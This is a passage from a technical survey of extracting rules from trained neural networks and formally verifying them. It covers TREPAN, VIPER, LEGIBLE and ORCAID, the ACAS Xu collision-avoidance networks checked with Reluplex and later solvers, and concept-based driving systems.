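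N measures how easy a node is to read, but not whether it still follows its source rule. In the invented example, N rose only from 1 to about 1.03 during training, although the node had switched from position to angle, so the record has to name the inputs. It should also allow for their units, since Yang warns that the weights mean little unless the inputs are on comparable scales. The trained node gives the angle 98% of the weight, but if position typically varies by about 1 and angle by about 0.1, the angle's share after adjusting for scale is closer to 86%.

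Putting the source rule back is the most direct way to find out whether a change was worth making. If the score barely falls, the developer can keep the expert's version and have one less change to justify. If it falls sharply, the expert has good reason to look at the new rule. However, the score reflects only what the reward measures, so a rule that guards against a rare accident might seem worthless.

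The developer has to save the starting tree and log each added node during training, because neither can be recovered from the final weights. The record should also preserve the expert's mistakes. One participant in the wildfire study, presumably by accident, described a strategy in which the drone moves east when its target is to the west. If training reversed that rule, the node's conformance would fall, and a reviewer with the original wording could see that training had corrected the participant's mistake.

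## Recovering rules by questioning a trained network

Recording how each node changed requires the starting tree, and many networks never had one. Anyone who can run such a network can still use pedagogical extraction, which treats the network as an *oracle*, using its outputs without examining its internals.

### A test with a known answer

One way to test such a method is to train a network on known rules and see whether the method recovers them. *Why did you do that?* (Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) tests this with an imaginary self-driving car that has to stop or go at a traffic light. The researchers used the known rules to label 50,000 random situations, made 2% of the labels noisy, and trained a small network on 45,000 of the situations. The network they kept was 99% accurate.

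They then ran the network for each light at one-meter intervals from 0 to 100 meters and noted where its output changed.

| Light | Source rule | Network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Stop if closer than 60 m, otherwise go | Stop up to 59 m, go from 60 m |
| Amber | Stop between 10 m and 80 m, otherwise go | Go up to 8 m, stop from 9 m to 78 m, go from 79 m |
| Green | Go | Go at every distance |

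The network differs from the source rules at about three of the 303 points, all under amber. At 79 meters it drives on, which does little harm because it will stop one meter later. At 9 meters it brakes, although the source rule treats a car at that distance as too close to stop. An expert would want to know about this second difference, even though it covers only a meter.

Paçacı and colleagues turned the answers into rules using *inductive logic programming*, which searches for a short logic program that reproduces a set of examples. The search could not handle all the inputs at once, so they gave it only four red-light examples. It returned the source rule exactly: under a red light, stop below 60 meters and otherwise go. They did not run the search on amber, the only light for which training had changed the rule.

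The paper's English translation of the recovered program mistakenly swaps the two actions, so the printed rule makes the car drive through nearby red lights and stop for distant ones. An auditor who read only the English would have thought the network was dangerous. The final wording of a recovered rule therefore needs to be checked against the network too.

The search for a program also failed when the network was less than 90% accurate. The number of questions is a bigger obstacle. One numerical input and three lights needed 303 runs, but ten numerical inputs at the same resolution would need about 10²⁰, so a practical method has to test only selected input combinations.

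### TREPAN: asking where the tree is most often wrong

Craven and Shavlik developed an influential way of choosing them in the 1990s. Their program, TREPAN, produced the heart-disease tree whose 94.1% fidelity appears in the first section. It grows a decision tree to match the network's answers:

1. **Label the training cases** with the network's answers instead of the correct ones, and start with a tree that is a single leaf.
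2. **Pick the leaf with the most to gain.** A leaf's score is the share of cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those that it gets wrong. A leaf that receives 40% of cases and matches the network on 95% of them scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. One that receives 10% and matches on 70% scores 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first.
3. **Make up cases for that leaf.** TREPAN draws a random value for each input, as often as that value occurs in the training data, while respecting the tests that lead to the leaf. It continues until it has at least 1,000 cases, and runs the network on the new ones.
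4. **Choose a test** that separates the network's answers well. This can take the form "at least M of these N conditions", as in the rules that Towell and Shavlik recovered from KBANN.
5. **Stop** when nearly all the cases at a leaf get the same answer, or when the tree has 15 tests.

As a decision tree grows, each branch has fewer real cases to learn from. If a tree halves 303 heart patients at each level, only about 19 are left in each branch after four levels, too few to choose the next test reliably. TREPAN makes up for the shortage by generating as many new cases as it needs and having the network label them.

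On a task of recognizing stretches of DNA that code for proteins, a standard tree fitted directly to the data had 155 tests and was 90.3% accurate. TREPAN's tree had 10 tests, with 36 conditions in total, and was 91.4% accurate. The network was 94.1% accurate, and TREPAN's tree agreed with it on 92.4% of cases.

Fidelity was lowest for promoters, at 85.7%. The network and the tree had similar accuracy, 90.6% and 87.6%, but they disagreed on about 67 of the 468 sequences. The tree's tests also refer only to letters of DNA. KBANN's recovered rules could show that training had discarded the intermediate conclusion "conformation", but a method that uses only the network's inputs and outputs can't recover such conclusions.

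### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

Controllers are harder to copy than classifiers because each action affects which state comes next. A tree may imitate a controller well in the states the controller visits, then make one mistake and end up in a state that appears nowhere in its training data. An earlier method called DAgger deals with this by letting the tree take control and asking the network what it would have done in each state the tree reaches. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, adds a weight for each state:

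1. Let the network control the system, and record each state and the action it takes.
2. Weight each recorded state by how much the worst possible action there would cost.
3. Draw a training set in proportion to the weights, and fit an ordinary decision tree to it.
4. Let the tree control the system, and record the states it reaches.
5. Run the network on those states, add its actions to the record as the right answers, and return to step 2.

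After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. For the video game Pong, it ran 80 rounds and recorded 10 games in each.

The weight of a state s is

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a now and following the network afterwards. V(s) is the same total when the network also chooses the current action, and "min" picks the worst action available.

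An invented example has 100 recorded states. In 95 of them, the worst action loses 1 point, and in the other 5, which are close to an obstacle, it loses 100. Tree A matches the network in all the ordinary states and none of the dangerous ones. Tree B differs from the network in 20 ordinary states but matches it in all the dangerous ones.

| | Fidelity | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 95% | 5 × 100 = 500 |
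| Tree B | 80% | 20 × 1 = 20 |

Plain fidelity counts every case equally, so it favors the tree that hits the obstacle. VIPER's weights address this directly by making the five dangerous states about 84% of the training set it draws, so the tree learner prioritizes them.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the controller with higher fidelity to the network can even perform worse. Their example works like a corridor, described here with illustrative numbers. A door near the left end leads to 30 points, the right end gives 29.5, and the left end gives nothing. The network walks left and takes the door. A controller that always goes left agrees with it in 9 of the 10 states it passes through, but misses the door and scores 0. One that always goes right agrees in only 1 of the 10 states but scores 29.5.

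VIPER's weights would not fix this case. In the proof, the loss from a mistake depends on the action actually taken, whereas VIPER weights each state by the loss from the worst available action. At almost every point in the corridor, some action ends the run with no reward, so nearly all the states get the same weight and "always left" still scores better. The weights help most when only a few states are dangerous.

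For networks that output only a probability for each action and have no Q, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability instead. The weight then depends on how low a probability the network gives its least likely action, so a dangerous state gets little weight if the network mistakenly gives all actions similar probabilities.

### Tree sizes and what a solver could prove

A tree has one rule for each leaf, which makes the number of rules about half the number of nodes.

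| Task | Nodes | Rules | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole, moving right | 3 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 16 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

A small gain in performance can require a much larger tree. In Atari Pong, a VIPER tree with 127 nodes scored 20 out of 21, and a perfect score took six times as many nodes. DAgger without the weights needed 3,459 nodes to score 20 and 7,967 to score 21. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, so even they are larger than they have to be.

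Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. In simplified Pong, the ball moves in straight lines and the tree compares numbers with thresholds, so linear inequalities can describe the whole game. A program called Z3 searches for a starting position from which the ball gets past the paddle. If none exists, Z3 has proved that the tree never loses.

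Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it, although the tree had played perfectly in testing. Bastani and colleagues traced the failure to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action, and Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

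The network did not have this flaw. Extraction had introduced it, and ordinary testing had missed it. But Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network, which had 600 neurons according to their conference poster, had flaws of its own.

Their other proofs are narrower. For cart pole, they used Z3 to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps under a simplified version of the physics. In a second cart-pole task, they tried to prove that the pole settles upright. The network and the tree copied from it both earned the full reward but failed this check, because the reward required only that the pole not fall. The proof succeeded when the tree was copied from a classical control method instead.

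The researchers had no equations of motion for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree wins. Instead, they calculated how far the inputs can shift before the tree's action changes, which took under three seconds per state. The same calculation for a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four states, and had not finished after an hour in the fifth.

### LEGIBLE: testing recovered rules on the controller

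A recovered rule can also be used to test the network it came from. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIBLE, which runs a controller for 600 episodes and looks for rules about which actions it takes or avoids, without trying to describe all of its behavior. LEGIBLE keeps only rules that are right at least 90% of the time and apply in at least 1% of states. It uses the controller's Q-values to find the avoided actions, so it needs slightly more access than a pure oracle provides.

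In Pac-Man, one recovered rule was not to go north if there is a wall and no food to the north. A person then supplies a symmetry of the game, such as that rotating the board by 90 degrees shouldn't matter. LEGIBLE uses the symmetry to produce the matching rules for east, south and west, and forces the controller to follow them. If the score rises, as it did with the wall rule, the controller had learned the rule in one direction but not in general.

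The symmetry is expert knowledge, so the test partly measures whether the network does what an expert says it should in situations related to those it handles well.

Tappler and colleagues tested controllers for six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. In Pac-Man, between 8% and 16% of the rule sets exposed a weakness, compared with at most 2% when they interfered with randomly chosen actions. The driving results were less clear. Only 5% of the rule sets exposed a weakness on the plain highway, which could be chance given the statistical threshold. Randomly generated rules did better in three of the five driving tasks.

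Enforcing the best combination of rules helped more than further training. In the largest Pac-Man level with power-up capsules, the average score rose from 1,591 to 2,014, whereas training for twice as long gave 1,552. On a roundabout, the score rose from 361 to 777, compared with 499 after longer training. At an intersection, it barely changed. All of these tests measure improvement by reward, so they would miss a weakness that the reward doesn't reflect.

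### ORCAID: rules for continuous actions

VIPER's rules select from a list of actions. In continuous control, a tree with one constant per leaf needs many leaves to approximate a smooth response. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of leaves by using tests that compare a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold, putting a linear formula in each leaf, and merging neighboring leaves if one formula fits both. Like DAgger, it lets its rules take control and queries the network. For mountain car, in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, two rules matched the network's performance.

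The table compares ORCAID with ordinary trees built using the same loop, which is roughly VIPER without its weights. Reward is shown as a percentage of the network's reward. Size is the number of numerical values and conditions in the rules, but this measure overstates the size of ordinary trees because it counts every input at each of their leaves.

| Task | ORCAID reward | ORCAID size | Ordinary tree reward | Ordinary tree size |
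|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 98% | 24 | 99% | 185 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 62 | 95% | 2,384 |
| Double pendulum | 103% | 146 | 5% | 4,147 |
| Lunar lander | 90% | 316 | 39% | 4,099 |
| Hopper | 89% | 720 | 17% | 4,238 |
| Half-cheetah | 78% | 3,215 | 47% | 6,032 |

With continuous actions, two models almost never give the same output, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure fidelity by the average squared difference between the actions. On the double pendulum, ORCAID and an older rule learner called Cubist had the same error, but ORCAID earned 103% of the network's reward and Cubist only 69%, even though Cubist's model was 11 times as large as ORCAID's. Small errors at the wrong moment topple the pendulum, and the average doesn't show when errors happen.

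In lunar lander, each extra level of the tree roughly doubled the size of the rules but bought less and less:

| Size | 27 | 63 | 141 | 316 | 625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the network's reward | 38% | 49% | 72% | 90% | 92% |
| Average squared error | 0.102 | 0.088 | 0.077 | 0.071 | 0.067 |

### Whether anyone can read the result

A model with few rules can still be hard to read. One ORCAID model of a swimming robot has only two rules, but the test that separates them adds up five weighted inputs, and one of the model's formulas uses seven. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to grade the rules for readability and left a human study for future work. The language models usually graded ORCAID's rules higher than those from ordinary trees and Cubist.

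*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) also measured readability without readers, on a much larger scale. The researchers copied trained networks into about 40,000 simpler controllers, including trees, linear formulas and very small networks, and rewrote each controller as a plain sequence of Python steps. They used the time it took to compute one decision to approximate the effort of following that decision, and the length of the program to approximate the effort of reading all of it.

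Trees did well on the first measure because each decision uses only one path, but a small network could beat a tree on the second. No type of controller was best everywhere. A small network offered the best trade-off in lunar lander, while a tree did in Pong. None of the simpler controllers reached the target score in the game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs.

A developer can also shrink a tree after extracting it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, remove the branches that a controller uses least, run the smaller tree, and undo the change if the reward falls too far. They record every accepted edit and its effect on the reward for reviewers to see. In one version of lunar lander, the network scored 262 and a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 236. Pruning the tree to 32 leaves lowered its score to 206. Results varied so much between runs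 that a tree with 126 leaves scored only 164.

Cutting rarely used branches carries the same risk as Towell and Shavlik's removal of idle inputs. Ringer and Tokic's reward check protects a branch needed in emergencies only if an emergency occurs in the test runs.

### Matching answers for different reasons

Agreement in the tested states is weak evidence of agreement in untested ones. For example, the traffic-light network was never trained on red and green lit together, and the source rules don't cover that case. Paçacı and colleagues point out that probing can easily include such states. VIPER reaches them only if they occur while the network or the tree is in control.

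Even when the rules match the network's answers, they may give the wrong reasons for them, which is Rudin's main complaint about surrogates. Suppose the cars in a simulator always slow down as they approach a red light, so that low speed and short distance go together. A network that brakes because the light is close and a tree that brakes because the car is slow will agree in every recorded state. If a car then approaches the light too fast, the network will brake but the tree will not. An investigator who relied on the tree would look for the fault in the wrong place.

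Questioning the network can separate these two explanations, because the queries can include a fast car close to the light. TREPAN generates such cases automatically, since it draws each input separately. However, it also queries the network on impossible cases, such as combinations of findings that no patient has, and may use part of its tree to classify them. VIPER queries only states that occur while the network or the tree is running, in which speed and distance remain linked. ORCAID falls between the two, adding a little random noise to each input of the states it has encountered.

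Paçacı and colleagues suggest comparing the recovered rules with the network on random inputs. If the two agree on all 3,000 inputs tested, one can be about 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.1% of inputs drawn the same way. But if a controller makes ten decisions a second, a 0.1% rate could still mean a disagreement about every 100 seconds. Proving that a rule holds for the network on every input requires analyzing the network itself, which researchers have done for aircraft collision avoidance.

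### Using the rules instead of the network

If a developer deploys the recovered rules and uses the network only to derive them, the rules don't need to match the network, because they make the decisions themselves. Bastani and colleagues' proof that the repaired Pong tree never loses applies only if the tree, rather than the network, plays the game. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also suggest that rules like theirs could replace the network.

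The tree then needs to be tested separately, as the flaw in Pong shows. It may also perform worse than the network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that if a tree can't approximate the network well, the extracted controller performs poorly. In Ringer and Tokic's experiments, a tree with up to 1,024 leaves matched the network on the swimming robot but earned less than half the network's reward on a walking one. Copying doesn't always reduce performance, though. On one version of lunar lander, the tree scored 233 and the network 149.

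A deployed tree may also be too large for a person to review. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it is always possible to list the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but that nobody can work through a very deep tree by hand. Z3 can check a property of such a tree if somebody has thought to write it down. In the pneumonia study, by contrast, clinicians noticed the asthma rule while reading the rules, though they had not been looking for it.

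The network used to train the Atari Pong tree took the screen image as input, but the tree needs the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. In a car, a tree's inputs would probably come from another neural network that processes camera images. Deploying the tree would let people read how it chooses an action, but its rules wouldn't show whether that network had identified a red light correctly.

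Where the tree performs well enough and source rules exist, deploying the tree makes it much easier to compare the system's decisions with those rules. If the rules use the same inputs as the tree and simple thresholds, a solver like Z3 could search for any state where the rules and the tree choose different actions. For the amber light, it would find the disagreement at 9 meters without trying every distance.

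## Aircraft collision avoidance: from written logic to a table to neural networks

Researchers have also built solvers that check neural networks instead of decision trees. One of the main test cases is a set of 45 networks that determine which way an unmanned aircraft should turn when another aircraft comes close. These networks approximate a table of numbers from a system designed to replace logic that engineers wrote by hand. The move from written logic to a table changed what a decision can be traced to, and so did the move from the table to networks.

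### Logic that engineers wrote

Engineers developed the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) after midair collisions between airliners. All large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry it, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). The current version, TCAS II, tells pilots to climb or descend.

The logic of TCAS II consists of explicit conditions. A much simplified condition, with illustrative numbers, might tell the pilot to climb or descend if the two aircraft will pass within 25 seconds and less than 600 feet apart in height. An investigator can trace an advisory to the lines that produced it and see which threshold the encounter crossed. As with MYCIN, the investigator can't learn from those lines why the threshold is 25 seconds and not 30.

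*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that TCAS II often raises false alarms, which add to pilots' workload. ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS II, is designed to reduce both collisions and unnecessary alerts.

### A table computed from a model and costs

For ACAS X, experts don't write down when to alert. They supply a probabilistic model of how the aircraft may move and a set of costs, with a very high cost for a near collision and lower ones for disturbing the pilot. A computer then calculates a score Q for every action a in every state s:

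Q(s, a) = −cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

P is the model's probability that state s′ comes next, and "max" picks the best action available in that state. The system recommends the action with the highest score.

Suppose the experts set a penalty of 1,000 points for a near collision and 2 for an alert (all the numbers here are invented). In some state, the modeled risk of a near collision is 0.5% if the aircraft flies straight and 0.1% if it turns. The expected penalty is 5 for flying straight and 3 for turning (1 for the collision risk plus 2 for the alert), so the table's entry for that state is to turn. If the experts raise the alert penalty to 6, the expected penalty for turning rises to 7 and the entry changes to flying straight.

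Each table entry can be traced to the probabilities and costs used to compute it, but not to a written rule for that situation. Experts can dispute any of these probabilities and costs, but changing one may alter entries throughout the table. The table itself also needs checking, because nobody wrote its advice directly. The need to verify the ACAS X tables motivated *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021).

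ACAS Xa is the version for aircraft with pilots, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the ACAS Xu table for horizontal turns. Its seven inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination of inputs, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left and right.

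The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing states where the scores vary smoothly makes it 180 times smaller, but this still leaves 120 million states and 600 million scores, or more than 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues wanted to use less than 120 megabytes, so that the system could run on older aircraft computers and avoid the expense of certifying new hardware.

The adopted standards cover the table-based systems. The US standards body RTCA issued DO-385 for ACAS Xa and DO-386 for ACAS Xu, and the European equivalents are ED-256 and ED-275. The 45 networks remained a research design, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes them as an alternative design for ACAS Xu. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still called ACAS X a future system.

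### Replacing the table with networks

Julian and colleagues first considered decision trees, which would have been easier to check. But even trees as large as 100 megabytes gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states. A neural network with about 600,000 weights took up only 2.4 megabytes and differed from the table in 2.02% of states.

The network therefore matched the table in about 98% of the 120 million states and differed in about 2.4 million. In a comparison of training methods, networks trained with the better method matched the table in 90% to 94% of the states where the table ordered a turn, compared with 72% to 74% for ordinary training. The better method added a penalty when the network scored the best action too low or another action too high.

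The network's departures from the table aren't always harmful. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had 1.27 near collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.55 for the table. The table uses the scores of the nearest stored state, whereas the network's scores change smoothly between states.

The network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, which was too slow for encounters with many aircraft. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five inputs and returns five scores. The following results come from 10 million simulated encounters and use an updated table. A reversal is a change in the direction of the advised turn.

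| System | Near collisions per 10 million encounters | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1,846 | 4.8% |
| One penalty moved out of the networks | 1,564 | 4.4% |
| Networks also trained for later adjustments | 1,451 | 3.1% |

The first version had 25% more near collisions than the table. The final version had slightly fewer than the table, though the difference of 21 could easily be due to chance.

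Both improvements involved rules that the designers had added. One rule lowered the score of "clear of conflict" when an advisory was already in force and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they flew straight on. This created an abrupt drop in the scores that the networks reproduced badly, and trying to fit it made them less accurate elsewhere. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and applied it to the networks' output with ordinary code, where an investigator can still find it.

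The second improvement dealt with how designers adjust the scores during operation, for example to keep a strong turn from ending too early. These adjustments changed the table's advice but affected the networks much less, because training had widened the gap between the best score and the rest. As a result, the designers had lost some control over the system even though they had not changed any rule. Julian and colleagues restored much of that control by training the networks on the table's adjusted advice.

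### Stating a rule and searching for an exception

An expert can state a rule and have a solver search for an input on which the network breaks it, instead of extracting rules from the network. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the network follows the rule for every input in the stated range, including those between test points.

The ACAS Xu networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z), where z is the unit's weighted sum. A unit is *active* when z is positive and it outputs z, and *inactive* when z is negative and it outputs 0. Once the solver has determined which units are active, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve.

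An invented network with two such units shows how this works. Its input x is the distance to the intruder in thousands of feet, and it raises an alert if its output y is above 0:

h₁ = max(0, 4 − x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂ − 2

The expert's rule requires the network to alert at every distance from 0 to 3. The solver searches for a distance in that range where y is 0 or less, which would violate the rule.

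1. **Settle what it can.** In this range, 4 − x is at least 1, so h₁ is always active and equals 4 − x.
2. **Split on the other unit.** x − 1 can be negative or positive, so the solver considers both cases for h₂.
3. **Inactive case.** Here x is at most 1 and h₂ is 0, so y = 2 − x, which is at least 1. There is no exception.
4. **Active case.** Here x is at least 1 and h₂ is x − 1, so y = (4 − x) + (x − 1) − 2 = 1. There is no exception.

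The rule therefore holds. If training had changed the −2 in the last equation to −3.5, the active case would give y = −0.5, and the solver could return x = 2 as a counterexample.

Thrun's 1994 method, *validity interval analysis*, is a forerunner of this approach. *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes the method, which gives each unit a range of possible values, assumes that the rule fails, and narrows the ranges by working forwards and backwards through the network. In the example, an exception to the rule needs h₁ + h₂ to be at most 2. Since h₁ is at least 1, h₂ can be at most 1, so x is at most 2. Since h₂ is at least 0, h₁ can be at most 2, so x is at least 2. That leaves only x = 2, where h₁ + h₂ is 3. This contradicts the limit of 2, so the rule holds.

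Thrun tested the method on a network that modeled a robot arm, looking for rules about which joint angles keep the arm from hitting its table. One rule, with conditions on only two joints, covered 17.1% of all configurations. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions was curved, so covering more of the space took many more rules. The first 100 covered 47.8%, and 10,000 covered 84.4%. The method also handles each layer separately, which can leave the ranges too wide to confirm a rule that is true.

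Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, can settle such cases by splitting. Each ACAS Xu network they tested had 300 ReLU units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Reluplex avoids trying most of them by postponing the splits. It picks trial values that may temporarily violate the ReLU equations, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. After it had split on about 10% of the units, the narrowed ranges often determined whether each remaining unit was active or inactive.

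Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple questions, with a four-hour limit per question. The best of the existing solvers solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

### Ten rules for the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues then tested ten rules about how the networks should behave. In these networks, the lowest score marks the best advisory.

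| | Rule | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
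| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 |
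| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, on another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Katz and colleagues responded differently to the two refuted rules. For rule 8, Reluplex found an input where the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the team planned to correct it by retraining. For rule 2, they decided that the networks' behavior was acceptable, which meant the rule was stricter than necessary. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so they may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away.

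### Faster solvers

Researchers now compare solvers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same ten rules, with rules 1 to 4 now applied to all 45 networks. This gives 186 cases, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Three solvers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, resolved every case, proving that the rule holds in 139 and refuting it in 47.

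Rule 1 shows the progress most clearly. Reluplex took 110 hours to prove it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. PyRAT proved it for all 45 in a little over a minute, excluding start-up time, although it ran on newer hardware with a graphics processor. The totals also imply that rule 7, on which Reluplex timed out, is false, meaning that the network can advise a strong turn even when the vertical separation is large.

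α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, calculates upper and lower limits on a network's output for a whole region of inputs at once. It splits a region or a unit only where those limits are too loose to settle the question, and it processes many of the resulting cases in parallel. It also answered all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million weights. But size isn't the only source of difficulty. On 60 questions about smaller image classifiers, many of them chosen because they were hard, it answered 38.

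A proof can be wrong if the solver that produced it makes errors. Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues say they cannot guarantee its results because of this. On rule 2, it reported violations in 35 of 36 networks, while the 2026 results seem to show only 34. Either rounding or a small change in how the competition states the rule might explain the difference. In the competition's main track, the organizers counted 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed solver, and one from α,β-CROWN. They hope eventually to require solvers to produce proofs that another program can check.

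### What the ten rules leave out

The formal version of Rule 3 is narrower than its wording suggests. It applies only if the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with both at high speed. These conditions cover about one part in 40 million of a network's input space by volume. That part may well be one of the most dangerous, but the proof does not apply to an intruder at 1,400 feet. Like Z3, these solvers check only the properties that people specify.

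Because the table holds an answer for every stored state, a network can be checked against it at each one. Christensen and colleagues do this in a design called a *safety net*, and save the table's answer wherever the two disagree. In operation, the system looks for a saved answer first and uses the network only if there isn't one. For two simplified, open-source collision avoidance systems, the best networks matched at least 97% of the table. The combined system agreed with the table at every stored state and was almost 1,000 times smaller than the table in one case and more than 10 times smaller in the other. The full ACAS X state spaces are up to 10,000 times larger than those of the two simplified systems.

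This comparison doesn't cover inputs that fall between the stored states. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety-net study that did cover them, by dividing the input space into 304,000 boxes and using solvers to check each whole box. That study considered only one pair of speeds and only aircraft that had already lost vertical separation.

Even a network that always agreed with the table might not prevent every collision. A rule about one advisory doesn't cover what happens after the aircraft turns, the intruder moves and the network issues another advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed whole encounters and found that the early networks did not always keep the aircraft apart, even under assumptions that should have made the task easier: perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder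 that flew in a straight line. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified the safety of whole encounters, but for simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X.

### How hard it is to check rules in general

Even with faster solvers, checking a rule remains hard in the worst case. Wurm showed that confirming a rule is co-NP-complete, as described in the first section. Katz and colleagues prove that the counterpart problem, finding an exception to a rule, is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

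The proof by Katz and colleagues builds logic out of ReLU units. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it works as an OR. Enough of these units can encode any puzzle from a famously hard family called 3-SAT. A solver that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every one of those puzzles.

Wurm also studies two properties of rule sets. A set is *consistent* if some network could obey all of its rules at once. A set containing both rule 9, which requires a strong left turn after "weak right", and a rule against reversing a turn would be inconsistent. A set is *exhaustive* if it allows at most one output for each input. Wurm proves that deciding either property is co-NP-hard for if-then rules that compare inputs and outputs with thresholds. Experts who combine many such rules therefore can't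 rely on a quick test for contradictions or gaps.

Rules that require only that an output not fall as certain inputs rise never contradict each other, because a network that always gives the same output satisfies them all. They also never determine the output, since that constant could be any value.

Wurm also proves that if a finite set of threshold rules is consistent and exhaustive, the only network function it can describe is a constant one. Wherever a network's output varies with its input, a slightly different output within a small region would also satisfy the rules, so no finite list of such rules can determine all the scores of an ACAS Xu network. A list could determine which advisory has the best score in each state, as a decision tree does. But ACAS Xu also averages the scores over several possible states when its sensors are uncertain, so two networks that agree on the best advisory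 in every state could give different advice in flight.

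## Driving decisions: when a network keeps the rules but changes what their words mean

The expert rules for ACAS Xu refer to distances, angles and speeds, which reach the networks as numbers. Traffic rules refer to pedestrians and red lights, which a program has to find in a camera image before it can apply the rules. In one research design, a neural network uses the image to estimate the probability of each *concept*, a yes/no fact such as "there is a pedestrian". Fixed rules written by experts then turn the concepts into an action.

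Every decision then seems traceable by design. If the car stops, an investigator can see which concepts were on and which rule they triggered. Training leaves the rule exactly as the experts wrote it but can change what its words refer to. These systems depend on the same assumption that KBANN's developers had to make, that each unit keeps the meaning of its name.

### How a fixed rule trains a network

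Researchers call such systems *neuro-symbolic*. DeepProbLog, one of the best known, calculates the probability of an action by adding the probabilities of all combinations of concepts for which the rules give that action.

Take the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, otherwise go". Suppose the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. The car may go only if neither is present, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability of stopping is therefore 0.92.

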